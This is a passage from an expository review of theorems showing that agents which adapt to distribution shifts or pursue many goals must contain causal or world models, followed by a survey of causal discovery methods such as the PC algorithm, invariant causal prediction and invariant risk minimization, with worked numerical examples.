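Suppose exercise causes good sleep, and the guessing agent has a regret of at most 0.1 under every mixture. Guessing "sleeps well" earns 0.8q on average and guessing "sleeps badly" earns 1 - 0.8q. These differ by no more than 0.1 when q is between 0.5625 and 0.6875, so the agent can make either guess within that range. Its guess may flip anywhere in the range, so the observer's estimate of the true 0.8 may be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. With a regret of at most 0.01, the estimate would be between 0.79 and 0.81.

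Errors can grow along a chain. With regret of up to 0.1, the estimated share of gym members who sleep well may range from 0.59 to 0.72, when the true value is 0.65. Even if the observer knew exactly how exercise affects sleep, the estimated share of members who exercise could range from 0.65 to 0.87. This range would be wider if exercise had a weaker effect on sleep.

The observer may miss weak links. It draws an arrow from exercise to sleep only if the probability of good sleep must differ between do(X=1) and do(X=0), whatever mistakes the regret limit allows. Suppose making people exercise raised the share of good sleepers only from 46 to 54 percent. Even if the agent's guesses flipped at exactly the right points, an observer who knew only that its regret was at most 0.1 could narrow the two shares only to 41 to 51 percent and 49 to 59 percent. Because these ranges overlap, the observer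 would leave out the arrow even though the link is real. An agent can ignore a link this weak without losing much.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables that could be 0 or 1 and an agent with two possible decisions. They chose the direction of the arrow, the probabilities and the utility function at random. They calculated the better decision in each situation rather than training agents, and picked at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one was also within the regret limit. They then applied the method to these decisions to recover the direction of the arrow and the joint distribution.

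The method found the correct graph in about 90 percent of environments even when the regret limit was 30 percent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. Guessing the arrow's direction would be right 50 percent of the time. Errors in both the graph and the probabilities seemed to grow less than proportionally with regret.

The simulation probably makes recovery look easier than it would be with a real agent. The method estimates the flip point by drawing many values of q at random and counting how often the agent makes each decision. If the agent in the survey example guesses at random whenever q is between 0.5625 and 0.6875, its mistakes on either side of 0.625 cancel out, and the observer still gets 0.8. A trained agent may consistently make the same kind of mistake, and the estimate could then be off by as much as the theorem allows. The simulation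 also allowed only two possible graphs, both with an arrow between the variables.

### Could any agent adapt to so many shifts?

Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the new patients. To make good decisions under a wide range of treatments, the doctor must know how the diseases and their symptoms affect one another.

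The example makes the theorem's conclusion plausible, but no doctor meets its conditions. The agent must have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, including combinations that nobody could bring about. Richens and Everitt acknowledge this limitation and expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

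If an agent adapts to only some interventions, its behavior may not reveal how strong a causal effect is. In the survey example, suppose exercise causes good sleep and the agent copes only with interventions on exercise. An observer can apply do(X=1) with probability q and do(X=0) otherwise, which makes the probability of good sleep 0.8q + 0.2(1 - q). The agent's guess flips at q = 0.5, which shows that exercise improves sleep and that the probabilities of good sleep with and without exercise average 0.5. But the flip doesn't show what those probabilities are, since 0.9 and 0.1 would produce the same result.

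If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6, the guess would be "sleeps well" for every mixture, so the observer wouldn't discover the arrow. The agent wouldn't need to know about it either, as long as only exercise changed. So the objection is right about the full graph, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that an agent has to know whatever causal facts affect its best decision within the range of shifts it can handle.

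### Does telling the agent about the shift give away the answer?

An agent that is told which shift has occurred must still learn the causal relationships that determine the shift's effects. In the survey example, the agent receives the same description of the mixture whether exercise causes good sleep or good sleep causes exercise. Yet at q = 0.9, for instance, it should guess "sleeps well" in the first case and "sleeps badly" in the second.

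The description does tell the agent how the environment divides into variables, including hidden ones, and which of them changed. A real agent would have to work this out from what it observes. Richens and Everitt correctly reply that the theorems also cover an agent that infers the shift from its observations, provided it still has low regret. But such an agent may not exist. If the agent in the survey example neither knows the value of q nor observes anything, it has to treat q = 0 and q = 1 alike. When exercise causes good sleep, its best policy is to guess "sleeps well" 37.5 percent of the time, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.375. The regret is this high because the theorems compare the agent with a policy designed for the actual shift.

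An agent that acts repeatedly can sometimes find out what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that has a causal model but doesn't know which intervention has shifted its environment. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent acts over several steps but sees only part of the environment's state. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of state and shift, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and uses them to choose its actions. When it plans over a limited number of steps, the expected value of the best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard POMDP methods rely on. Because the method starts with a causal model, it shows how such a model can help an agent that hasn't been told about the shift, but not that the agent needs one.

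### When actions change the environment

The assumption that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment rules out most robots and control systems. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) writes that this assumption confines Richens and Everitt's original results to "a very limited set of decision tasks". Richens and Everitt made it mainly to simplify their proofs and expected that others could remove it.

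*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that an agent that adapts to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model, even when its actions affect the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, describes the algorithm for recovering this model in detail. In one example, an AI system controls a lawn sprinkler and knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Rain and the sprinkler both make the grass wet, and the system's utility rewards wet grass but penalizes using the sprinkler.

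In another example, an agent earns 1 if its decision D matches a variable A. The decision also influences a variable B, which may or may not influence A. The algorithm again looks for the mixture at which the best decision changes, this time mixing do(B=0) with do(A=1). The change occurs when do(B=0) has probability q = 5/7, so A is 0 with probability 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7 under do(B=0). Under do(B=1), the same procedure gives 0.1, which shows that B influences A. The decision's influence on B doesn't affect these results, because fixing B removes it.

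In exchange, the observer must also know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, what else directly affects those variables, and the probabilities that connect them. In the sprinkler example, the observer would need to know how the sprinkler and the rain affect the grass. The algorithm could then recover how the month affects rain, but it can't reveal what an agent knows about the immediate consequences of its actions. The environment must also satisfy a stronger version of domain dependence, in which no single decision is best for all values of the other variables that directly affect the utility.

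Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the algorithm to several agents by treating the decisions of all but one as ordinary variables that follow fixed policies. Observing the remaining agent is then enough to recover the parts of the causal model that the observer didn't have to know already, and to calculate the best policies for the other agents. For a POMDP, the algorithm considers two consecutive steps, treats the earlier decision as an ordinary variable, and can recover causal links within a step and from one step to the next.

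If the links change over time, two steps may not be enough. Over two days in the rainy season, irrigation may seem to have no effect on soil moisture because the soil is already saturated, but it does have an effect in the dry season. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the algorithm is currently practical only for small environments.

The workshop paper requires the agent to be optimal under every shift. Ceriscioli and Mohan wrote that they were working on agents with bounded regret, but the algorithm in their later paper still relies on optimal policies. Ceriscioli considers it an open question which combinations of assumptions about the task, the agent's performance and the observer's prior knowledge let the observer recover the most.

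*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids requiring optimality by changing what the agent has to be good at. The environment stays the same, and the agent faces many goals that amount to bets on how often an action in a given state will lead to a particular next state. If the agent's average regret over these goals is low, an observer can estimate the probability of each next state after each action with low average error. The agent may do badly on some goals and choose its actions partly at random, whereas Richens and Everitt limit its regret in every situation. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, these probabilities describe its effects.

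These probabilities generally don't show which variables influence one another within a state. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about agents with many goals has the same limit. The probabilities also don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Nayebi proves that this can remain unknown even when the agent is optimal for all the goals and the observer recovers every probability exactly.

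## What must an agent know to pursue many goals in an unchanged environment?

An agent that can pursue many goals in one environment must know how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Richens and colleagues proved this in 2025 for goals that take several steps. Later work extends the result to agents that act partly at random, see only part of their environment, or do well only in some situations. These probabilities are enough to plan for any new goal, but they leave out some of the causal knowledge an agent needs when the environment changes.

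### A single goal requires little

The theorem describes the environment as a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and actions. At each step, the environment is in one state and the agent takes one action. The next state is random, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For example, if a robot arm tries to grasp a block on a table, the next state might be "block in gripper" with probability 0.7. The probabilities stay the same over time, the agent sees the state, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model in this setting is an estimate of every transition probability, with a limit on the error.

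An agent with only one goal doesn't need most of this knowledge. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer learns about an environment from the policy that collects the most reward in it. The observer initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is equally likely to be the best. Learning which policy is best therefore provides 20 × log₂ 5 bits of information, or about 46 bits. In general, the amount is n log₂ m bits for n states and m actions, whatever the reward, as long as some states earn more than others.

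An environment of this size has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits are a very small part of a full model. The observer can learn from them which action is best in each state, but not how often that action works.

### Goals with several steps

Richens and colleagues consider agents that accept many goals. The simplest goals are to take a certain action now, be in a certain state at the next step, or reach a certain state eventually. An agent may have to achieve several of these in order, and it may have a choice between sequences. For example, a cleaning robot could have the goal of cleaning the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then returning to its charger. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is three here.

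The agent can be imperfect. It has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of achieving the goal is at least (1 - δ) times the highest possible probability for that goal. If the best policy would achieve a goal 60 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 54 percent of the time.

The theorem states that an observer can then use the agent's policy to estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

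√(2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ))).

For P = 0.7, this gives the following limits:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.098 | 0.131 | 0.293 |
| 500 | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.092 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.029 |

Greater goal depth can make up for a higher failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 500 must know this transition's probability slightly more accurately than an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 50. An agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit on the agent's error at depth 500 with a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.002, twice the probability, so the agent may treat the transition as impossible.

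The theorem also implies that if no agent can learn in advance how an environment works, none can be sure of doing well at deep goals there without learning more along the way.

For any fixed δ below 1, the error shrinks to zero as the depth grows. But few imperfect agents may be able to keep a fixed δ at every depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deterministic policy cannot do this if it is not optimal and looks only at the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, such a policy exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The 2025 theorem also covers policies that use the whole history, and the 2026 result does not rule out that some of these could keep a fixed δ. Even so, asking a given agent about ever deeper goals may not produce an ever more accurate model.

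### The either-or question behind the proof

Suppose an observer wants to find out how often the robot arm's grasp works, and the true probability is 0.7. The observer gives the agent the goal of attempting the grasp ten times with either at most k successes or more than k. The agent has to commit to one of these outcomes with its first action, for example by moving left for "at most k" and right for "more than k".

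After that, the agent has to keep returning to the block on the table and grasping until it has made ten attempts. It has no deadline and can always get back, so the only uncertainty is how many attempts succeed. The two options then have these probabilities:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
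| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An optimal agent moves right when k is 6 or less and left when k is 7 or more. The observer needs to record only these first moves, not the grasps. As in Richens and Everitt's proof about interventions, the point at which the agent's choice changes reveals a probability.

Nayebi estimates P by adding up the agent's probability of choosing "more than k" over all k from 0 to 10, subtracting one half and dividing by the number of attempts. Here the agent chooses "more than k" for seven values of k, so the estimate is 6.5/10 = 0.65. The choice would switch at the same k for any P between about 0.65 and 0.74, so ten attempts cannot narrow P further. A goal with more attempts narrows the range. A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the first move and two for each attempt.

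A failure rate of 0.1 makes no difference in this example, because at k = 6 and k = 7 the worse option is much less likely to succeed than the better one. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent may choose either option at both values of k, so the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75.

The proof requires competence only at these either-or goals, about one for each value of k, not at every goal of the same depth. But anyone who knows all the transition probabilities can plan for any goal in the environment. Richens and colleagues suggest, as Richens and Everitt do, that this could help explain how narrow training produces broader abilities.

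### Why immediate goals reveal no probabilities

Suppose the arm can grasp the block from above or from the side, and its goal is to be holding the block after its next action. If grasping from above works 70 percent of the time and grasping from the side works 60 percent, the best policy is to grasp from above. That would also be the best policy if the figures were 20 and 10 percent. The agent's choice shows that one action is at least as good as the other, but not how good either is.

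Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent with only immediate goals sets no limit on any single transition probability, even if the policy is optimal for every goal about the next state. Their proof uses environments where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal there, so any policy is compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1.

The either-or goals avoid this problem because both options depend on the same action. The agent compares the chance that a grasp works with the chance that it doesn't, rather than comparing a grasp from above with one from the side. Even for a single attempt, the agent's choice between "no success" and "one success" shows whether P is above or below one half.

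An observer can determine a probability only if the agent has a variety of goals, so that it has to weigh the same uncertain event against different alternatives. Planning far ahead is not enough by itself. The agents that Harwood and colleagues study maximize their reward over many steps, yet their policies contain only n log m bits about the environment.

### Recovering a model from an agent

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behavior, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They then applied a simplified procedure that offers the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. The procedure used only the agents' policies. These were the average errors in the recovered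 probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the agents with the most experience, because those agents did well at most goals. When the researchers measured depth by how deep each agent could go with an average regret of 0.04, the average error also fell with depth at about the rate that the theorem gives for the worst-case error.

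The experiment is weaker evidence about agents in general, because these agents had explicit world models. They estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used the estimates to work out which option was more likely to succeed. So the results show that one can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one. The procedure also recovers the agent's estimates with their errors included, which is probably why deeper goals hardly helped with the agents that had only 500 steps of experience.

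### Agents that are competent on average or in places

Nayebi uses the same either-or goals to prove the result about average regret, and the proof relies on a formula for regret. If the better option succeeds with probability 1/2 + m and the agent picks the worse option with probability w, its regret is 4mw/(1 + 2m), as a share of the best possible success rate. At k = 6 in the example above, m is 0.15, so picking the worse option one time in ten gives a regret of about 0.05. When the two options are almost equally likely to succeed, the agent can choose carelessly with almost no regret, so we can infer little about P from its choices there.

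The resulting bound on the average error is roughly 1.7/√n + 1.5r for n attempts and an average regret of r. This assumes one setting of a cutoff that separates close bets from clear ones, and it omits a small term that shrinks like 1/n. As n grows, the first term shrinks but the 1.5r term remains. Because the bound only limits the average error over all transitions, the agent may be badly wrong about a few of them, possibly including the one that matters most for a particular task.

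In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a version for agents that are competent with only some actions in some states. They define an affordance as a state-action pair in which the action achieves its intended result, such as picking up a block when nothing lies on top of it. If a deterministic agent does well at tasks that use its affordances, an observer can recover the transition probabilities for those pairs. The agent need not know what would happen for any other pair.

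The agent may also exceed its regret limit on some tasks. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the agent has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding it on each task. With 500 attempts, the estimate of a transition probability then has less than a 3 percent chance of being off by more than 0.035. But the proof assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which is doubtful because an agent that is wrong about P will tend to make the same mistake for several neighboring values of k. The paper's robotics experiments don't test this, because they use a language model as a partial world model for planning and don't recover a model from a policy.

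Lu and colleagues go further and examine one transition at a time. They have in mind tasks that hinge on a few steps, such as logging in to a website or submitting a form. The agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes. With ten attempts and P = 0.7, an optimal agent starts to prefer the lower number at r = 7, and the estimate is 7.5/11, or about 0.68. For n attempts and a failure rate of δ below one half, the error is at most

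(1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 - P)) / (1 - 2δ).

With 50 attempts, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.7, this bound is 0.039, compared with 0.068 from the 2025 theorem. But if δ stays at 0.1, this bound never falls below 0.026 however many attempts there are, whereas the 2025 bound keeps shrinking. The method also checks the agent's choices against the true transition probability before it issues a certificate. So it is useful for auditing an agent on steps that people already understand, but not for discovering how an unfamiliar environment works.

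### Randomized agents and simpler goals

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption but requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds half the time, whatever P is. No policy can succeed with probability greater than one, so the coin flipper's failure rate on these goals is at most one half, even though its choices contain no information about P.

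Below that limit, the observer can look at which option the agent chooses more often. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.18 at a depth of 51 and 0.043 at a depth of 501. These bounds are somewhat worse than those for deterministic agents. Cifuentes finds the difference reasonable, because an agent that mixes its choices can avoid learning exactly which option is best.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The goal "at most 6 successes in ten attempts" can be met by any of 848 different sequences of successes and failures. The simpler goals can be met by only two sequences, all successes or all failures.

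With P = 0.7, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.0282, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.0270, and eleven successes in a row have a probability of 0.0198. An optimal agent therefore prefers ten successes to three failures, but prefers three failures to eleven successes. These two choices show that P is between about 0.698 and 0.712. Counting successes in ten attempts gives a much wider range, although the goals are almost equally deep.

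For optimal agents and those with a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. This gain in precision depends on the agent caring about very unlikely events. In the example, it has to distinguish a 2.8 percent chance from a 2.7 percent chance. A real agent might reasonably ignore the difference, since it would fail at the goal about 97 percent of the time either way.

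### When the agent cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it sees only part of the environment's state. Cifuentes proves that the theorem for randomized agents still holds even if the agent sees nothing. The goals do not require the agent to observe its own progress. For example, a robot arm with its camera switched off can move at random and will eventually have attempted a grasp ten times, while someone who can see the table counts the successes. The arm only has to know which count is more likely, so that it can make the right first move.

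The result depends on two features of the goals. First, the goals refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. Second, they have no deadline, so moving at random carries no penalty. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals are about what the agent observes. If every state looks the same to the agent, P has no effect on which observations it gets, and the best policy contains no information about P. The result might also fail if the agent is penalized for slowness.

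Nayebi studies goals about observations directly. The agent bets on whether an event will occur in its future observations if it takes a given series of actions. Simple yes-or-no bets are not enough to recover the agent's forecasts. Suppose a hidden switch determines whether a light will stay on or off forever, and the agent hasn't seen the light yet. The best bet on every question about the light is the same whether the chance of "on" is 60 or 90 percent.

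An observer can tell the two cases apart by offering a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning as the alternative to each bet. With a 75 percent ticket, the agent should bet on the light if the chance of "on" is 90 percent, and take the ticket if it is 60 percent. Nayebi proves that if the observer uses K evenly spaced tickets and the agent's average regret is r, the average squared error of the recovered forecasts is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). With ten tickets and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.15. The observer has to repeat this for every event of interest, and recovers forecasts of observations rather than the transition probabilities between hidden states.

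Agents in such environments also need memory. Suppose a robot sees a sign at the start of a corridor and later reaches a junction that always looks the same. The charger is on the left with 90 percent probability if the sign pointed left, and with 10 percent probability if it pointed right. A robot that doesn't remember the sign must bet the same way in both cases, and however it bets, its regret averages at least 0.44 over the two. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent with low regret must remember any difference between past experiences that calls for opposite, confident bets. It can forget differences that none of its goals depend on.

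### Which causal facts the model contains

If we read the recovered probabilities as effects of the agent's actions, we assume that choosing an action counts as an intervention. This assumption would fail if something hidden influenced both the action and what happened next. Nayebi allows P to differ slightly from the probability of the next state given do(action), and this difference adds directly to the limit on the error.

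Nayebi uses an example to show that the transition probabilities can't settle what would have happened after a different action. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and two possible next states, also 0 and 1. In one environment, a hidden coin flip alone determines the next state. In another, the next state matches the coin flip after action 0 and is the opposite of it after action 1. Each action leads to each state half the time in both environments, so no goal can distinguish the two environments. Suppose the agent took action 0 and ended up in state 1. Action 1 would have led to state 1 in the first environment and to state 0 in the second. This problem disappears if each action always has the same result in a given state, because the transition probabilities then specify what each action would have led to.

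The probabilities also leave out causal links between variables at the same moment. Suppose an agent runs a health program, and each day's state records whether a person exercises and whether that person sleeps well. Whenever the agent sends a leaflet, the next day's state follows the percentages from the survey on exercise and sleep. The agent can use these percentages to plan for any goal about exercise and sleep without knowing which affects the other.

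If a new law makes everyone exercise, the share of good sleepers depends on whether exercise causes good sleep or good sleep causes exercise. An agent that has learned to achieve every goal under the old conditions may be unable to tell whether that share will rise.

Richens and colleagues conclude that domain generalization (coping with changes in the environment) requires strictly more knowledge than task generalization (coping with new goals). An agent can plan for any goal using transition probabilities, but these are not enough for domain generalization, because almost any set of them is compatible with causation in either direction between two variables at the same moment. So even perfect performance on new tasks does not guarantee that an agent will cope when the environment changes.

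The size of the gap depends on what the agent can do. If the health program could itself make people exercise, the transition probabilities for that action would include the share of people who then sleep well, and the agent would have to know whether exercise improves sleep. The more of the environment's variables an agent can set directly, the more of the causal graph it must learn to achieve its goals. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge task generalization requires.

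The claim that domain generalization requires strictly more knowledge also assumes that the same variables matter to both agents. Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers only the variables that affect a single utility function. An agent that only forecasts rain may know nothing about the price of bread, even if it adapts to every local intervention. If an agent accepts goals about every part of its environment, it also has to know how its actions affect bread prices.

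## Which training data allow causal structure to be learned?

The theorems about competence show what an agent must know if it performs well, but not that training can teach it. Richens and Everitt point out that if a causal model is not identifiable from an agent's training data, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot adapt to every local intervention. This holds even if training rewards the agent for good results.

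A training method turns data into a policy. If that policy has low regret after every local intervention, an observer can compute a causal model from it, so the data and the method's built-in assumptions must already have determined that model. If the data and assumptions fit two causal models that call for different actions, the method produces the same policy whichever model is true, and the policy fails under at least one of them. For example, someone who has only the original survey on exercise and sleep cannot know what to guess after everyone's exercise habits flip.

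Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden in the transfer problem. A little extra data can solve it. Suppose a campaign makes everyone sleep well, and the learner is told only what share of people now exercise. The learner can conclude that sleep affects exercise if that share rises from 50 to 80 percent, and that it doesn't if the share stays at 50 percent.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

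Pearl's three levels of questions are about observations, interventions, and what would have happened under different circumstances. Bareinboim and colleagues say that a level collapses into the one below if every causal model that agrees with the true one on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher level. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that this almost never happens. As in the theorems about local interventions, "almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of a collapse.

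The exceptions all involve inferring counterfactuals from experiments. For example, if Y simply copies X, experiments reveal this, and we then know what Y would have been for any other value of X. There are no exceptions when inferring the effects of interventions from observations, because every causal model has the same joint distribution as another model in which some intervention has a different effect. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) likewise concludes that a joint distribution never determines the effects of all interventions without added assumptions.

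Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half of all patients get a drug, and half of them recover whether they get it or not. The drug may be useless. But the same figures arise if there are four equally large groups of patients:

| Group | Gets the drug | Recovers with the drug | Recovers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
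| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Half of the treated patients recover (group 4), and so do half of the untreated ones (group 3). If everyone got the drug, three quarters would recover, because the doctors happen to withhold it from the only group it would help.

The theorem still allows causes to be learned from passive data under some assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that much of the research in their field is about which assumptions make such inferences valid.

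### What correlations alone reveal

Suppose the survey also asks about mood. Among good sleepers, 80 percent are in a good mood, and among bad sleepers 20 percent, whether or not they exercise. Exercise and mood are therefore correlated overall but independent among people who sleep equally well. If there are no hidden common causes, three graphs fit these figures:

| Graph | Share in a good mood if everyone exercises | What changes if someone randomizes sleep |
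|---|---|---|
| Exercise → sleep → mood | 68% | Mood |
| Mood → sleep → exercise | 50% | Exercise |
| Exercise ← sleep → mood | 50% | Both |

Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) describes three such graphs for linear equations with normally distributed noise. In the first graph, a chain, the effect of the first variable on the third is the product of the two coefficients along the chain. In the other two, that effect is zero. Even unlimited observational data cannot show which of the three graphs is right.

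A collider, a variable at which two arrows meet, produces a different pattern. Suppose half of all people exercise, half live on a quiet street, and the two are unrelated. People sleep well if they exercise, live on a quiet street, or both. Two thirds of good sleepers then live on a quiet street, but among good sleepers who don't exercise, everyone does. So exercise and street are independent overall but become dependent once we know how someone slept. Only a graph with both arrows pointing at sleep implies this, so adding the right third variable can reveal the direction of an arrow that data on two variables couldn't determine.

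Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders between variables that have no link to each other. The PC algorithm, a classic method that Ni describes, uses independence tests to find the links, then marks the colliders and adds any directions that follow. It often has to leave some links without a direction.

The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes. If a relaxed job made people both exercise and sleep well, the survey with the quiet streets could show the same pattern without exercise having any effect on sleep. The method also assumes faithfulness, which rules out effects that exactly cancel. If exercise improved sleep but also made people drink just enough coffee to undo the benefit, exercise and sleep would look unrelated. When the sample is small, near-cancellation is enough to mislead the tests.

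### Experiments

Randomizing a variable cuts the arrows into it, including those from hidden causes. As the table shows, one experiment that randomized how well people sleep would be enough to tell the three graphs apart. Randomizing exercise might not be enough, because if exercise affected neither sleep nor mood, the second and third graphs would both remain possible.

Experiments also rely on assumptions, mainly that the intervention directly affects only the variable it targets. If a sleeping pill also lifted people's mood by itself, it would look as if sleep had lifted their mood.

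### Environments that differ

Sometimes nobody can run an experiment, but the data come from several environments that differ in unknown ways. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction for this situation in 2016. For each set of candidate variables, their method tests whether the target Y has the same distribution given those variables in all environments. It then reports the variables that belong to every set that passes.

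The set of Y's direct causes must pass the test, provided that no environment changes Y's mechanism and no hidden confounder links Y to its causes. A variable that is in every passing set is therefore a direct cause. With finite data the tests can err, but the analyst can choose the error rate.

In the linear example with the imperfect instrument, Y = X1 + N and X2 = Y + E, so X1 is a cause of Y and the reading X2 an effect. What the method finds depends on what differs between two environments:

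| Difference between environments | Sets that pass | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | None |
| Variance of the instrument's noise E | The empty set, {X1} | None |
| Variance of X1 | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 |
| Both | {X1} | X1 |

In the second row, the shift shows that the instrument is unreliable but gives no evidence that X1 matters, because Y's distribution is the same in both environments. The method identifies a cause only if something has disturbed that cause.

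If the variance of N differed, Y's mechanism would have changed and no set would pass, so the analyst would at least know that an assumption had failed.

### Restrictions on equations and noise

Passive data from a single environment can reveal the direction of a causal arrow if we restrict the form of the relationship. Ni explains how this works for linear equations whose noise terms are independent and not normally distributed. Suppose X and N are independent, each equally likely to be -1 or 1, and Y = X + N. If we predict Y from X with a straight line, the error is N, which is independent of X. The best line for predicting X from Y is X = 0.5Y. Its error is 0 when Y is 2 or -2, but 1 or -1 when Y is 0. The size of the error therefore depends on Y, although the error and Y are uncorrelated, so no linear model with independent noise in which Y causes X could produce these data.

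If X and N were normally distributed, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions and the asymmetry would disappear. When the noise is close to normal, the asymmetry is small and may take a very large sample to detect. A curved relationship can also reveal the direction, because if the effect is a curved function of the cause plus independent noise, the cause usually can't be written as a function of the effect plus independent noise.

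Another restriction allows causal order to be learned even when the noise is normal. If all noise terms in a linear model have the same variance and there are no hidden common causes, the variable with the smallest variance has no causes within the model. For example, if Y = X + N, and X and the noise N each have variance 1, then Y has variance 2, so X comes first. But the result depends on the units. Recording X in units half as large would raise its variance to 4, and the method would then put Y first. Ni warns that even standardizing the data, a routine step in statistics, can destroy the information this method relies on.

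None of these restrictions can help determine the causal direction in the original survey. Its four percentages stay the same if we swap exercise and sleep, so any rule that treats the two variables alike has no basis for preferring one direction.

### Known time order

A cause cannot come after its effect, so if the survey recorded exercise on Monday, sleep on Monday night and mood on Tuesday, only the graph exercise → sleep → mood would remain. More generally, if we know the order of the variables and there are no hidden common causes, a variable's parents are the earlier variables that help to predict it once we know all the other earlier ones.

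Time order does not rule out hidden common causes. A barometer falls before a storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both. Time order also can't show how variables affect each other within the same moment, and an agent's transition probabilities leave this open too.

### Carrying results from one place to another

Pearl and Bareinboim's transportability theory starts with a known causal graph. Researchers mark the mechanisms that may differ between two settings, then work out whether data from one setting still determine the effect of an intervention in the other.

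Suppose a randomized trial in one town finds that 80 percent of day workers and 40 percent of shift workers would sleep well if everyone exercised. Shift workers make up 10 percent of this town's workers, so 76 percent of all workers would sleep well. In a second town, half the workers are shift workers. If the towns differ only in this way, and exercise doesn't affect who works shifts, the share there would be 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 percent.

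The correct calculation depends on the causal graph. If the trial had instead grouped people by body weight, which exercise can change, the same reweighting would generally give a wrong answer. If the second town is so hot that exercise affects sleep differently there, the trial alone doesn't determine the result.

### What invariant risk minimization promised

Invariant causal prediction tests every combination of named variables, which is infeasible for an image with a million pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposed using a neural network to do the search. One part of the network turns the raw input into features, and a second part makes predictions from them. Training looks for features for which a single predictor is optimal in every training environment.

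Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels. If it relies on green grass, the best way to use that feature will differ between environments where cows mostly stand on grass and environments where many stand on sand. The usual training objective is

prediction error + λ × invariance penalty.

The penalty is large if a small change to the predictor would reduce the error in some environment, since the predictor then isn't optimal there. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that the method can succeed only if the spurious correlations vary across the training environments while the relevant relationships stay the same. The paper creates this variation by constructing training sets in which the spurious correlations differ in strength.

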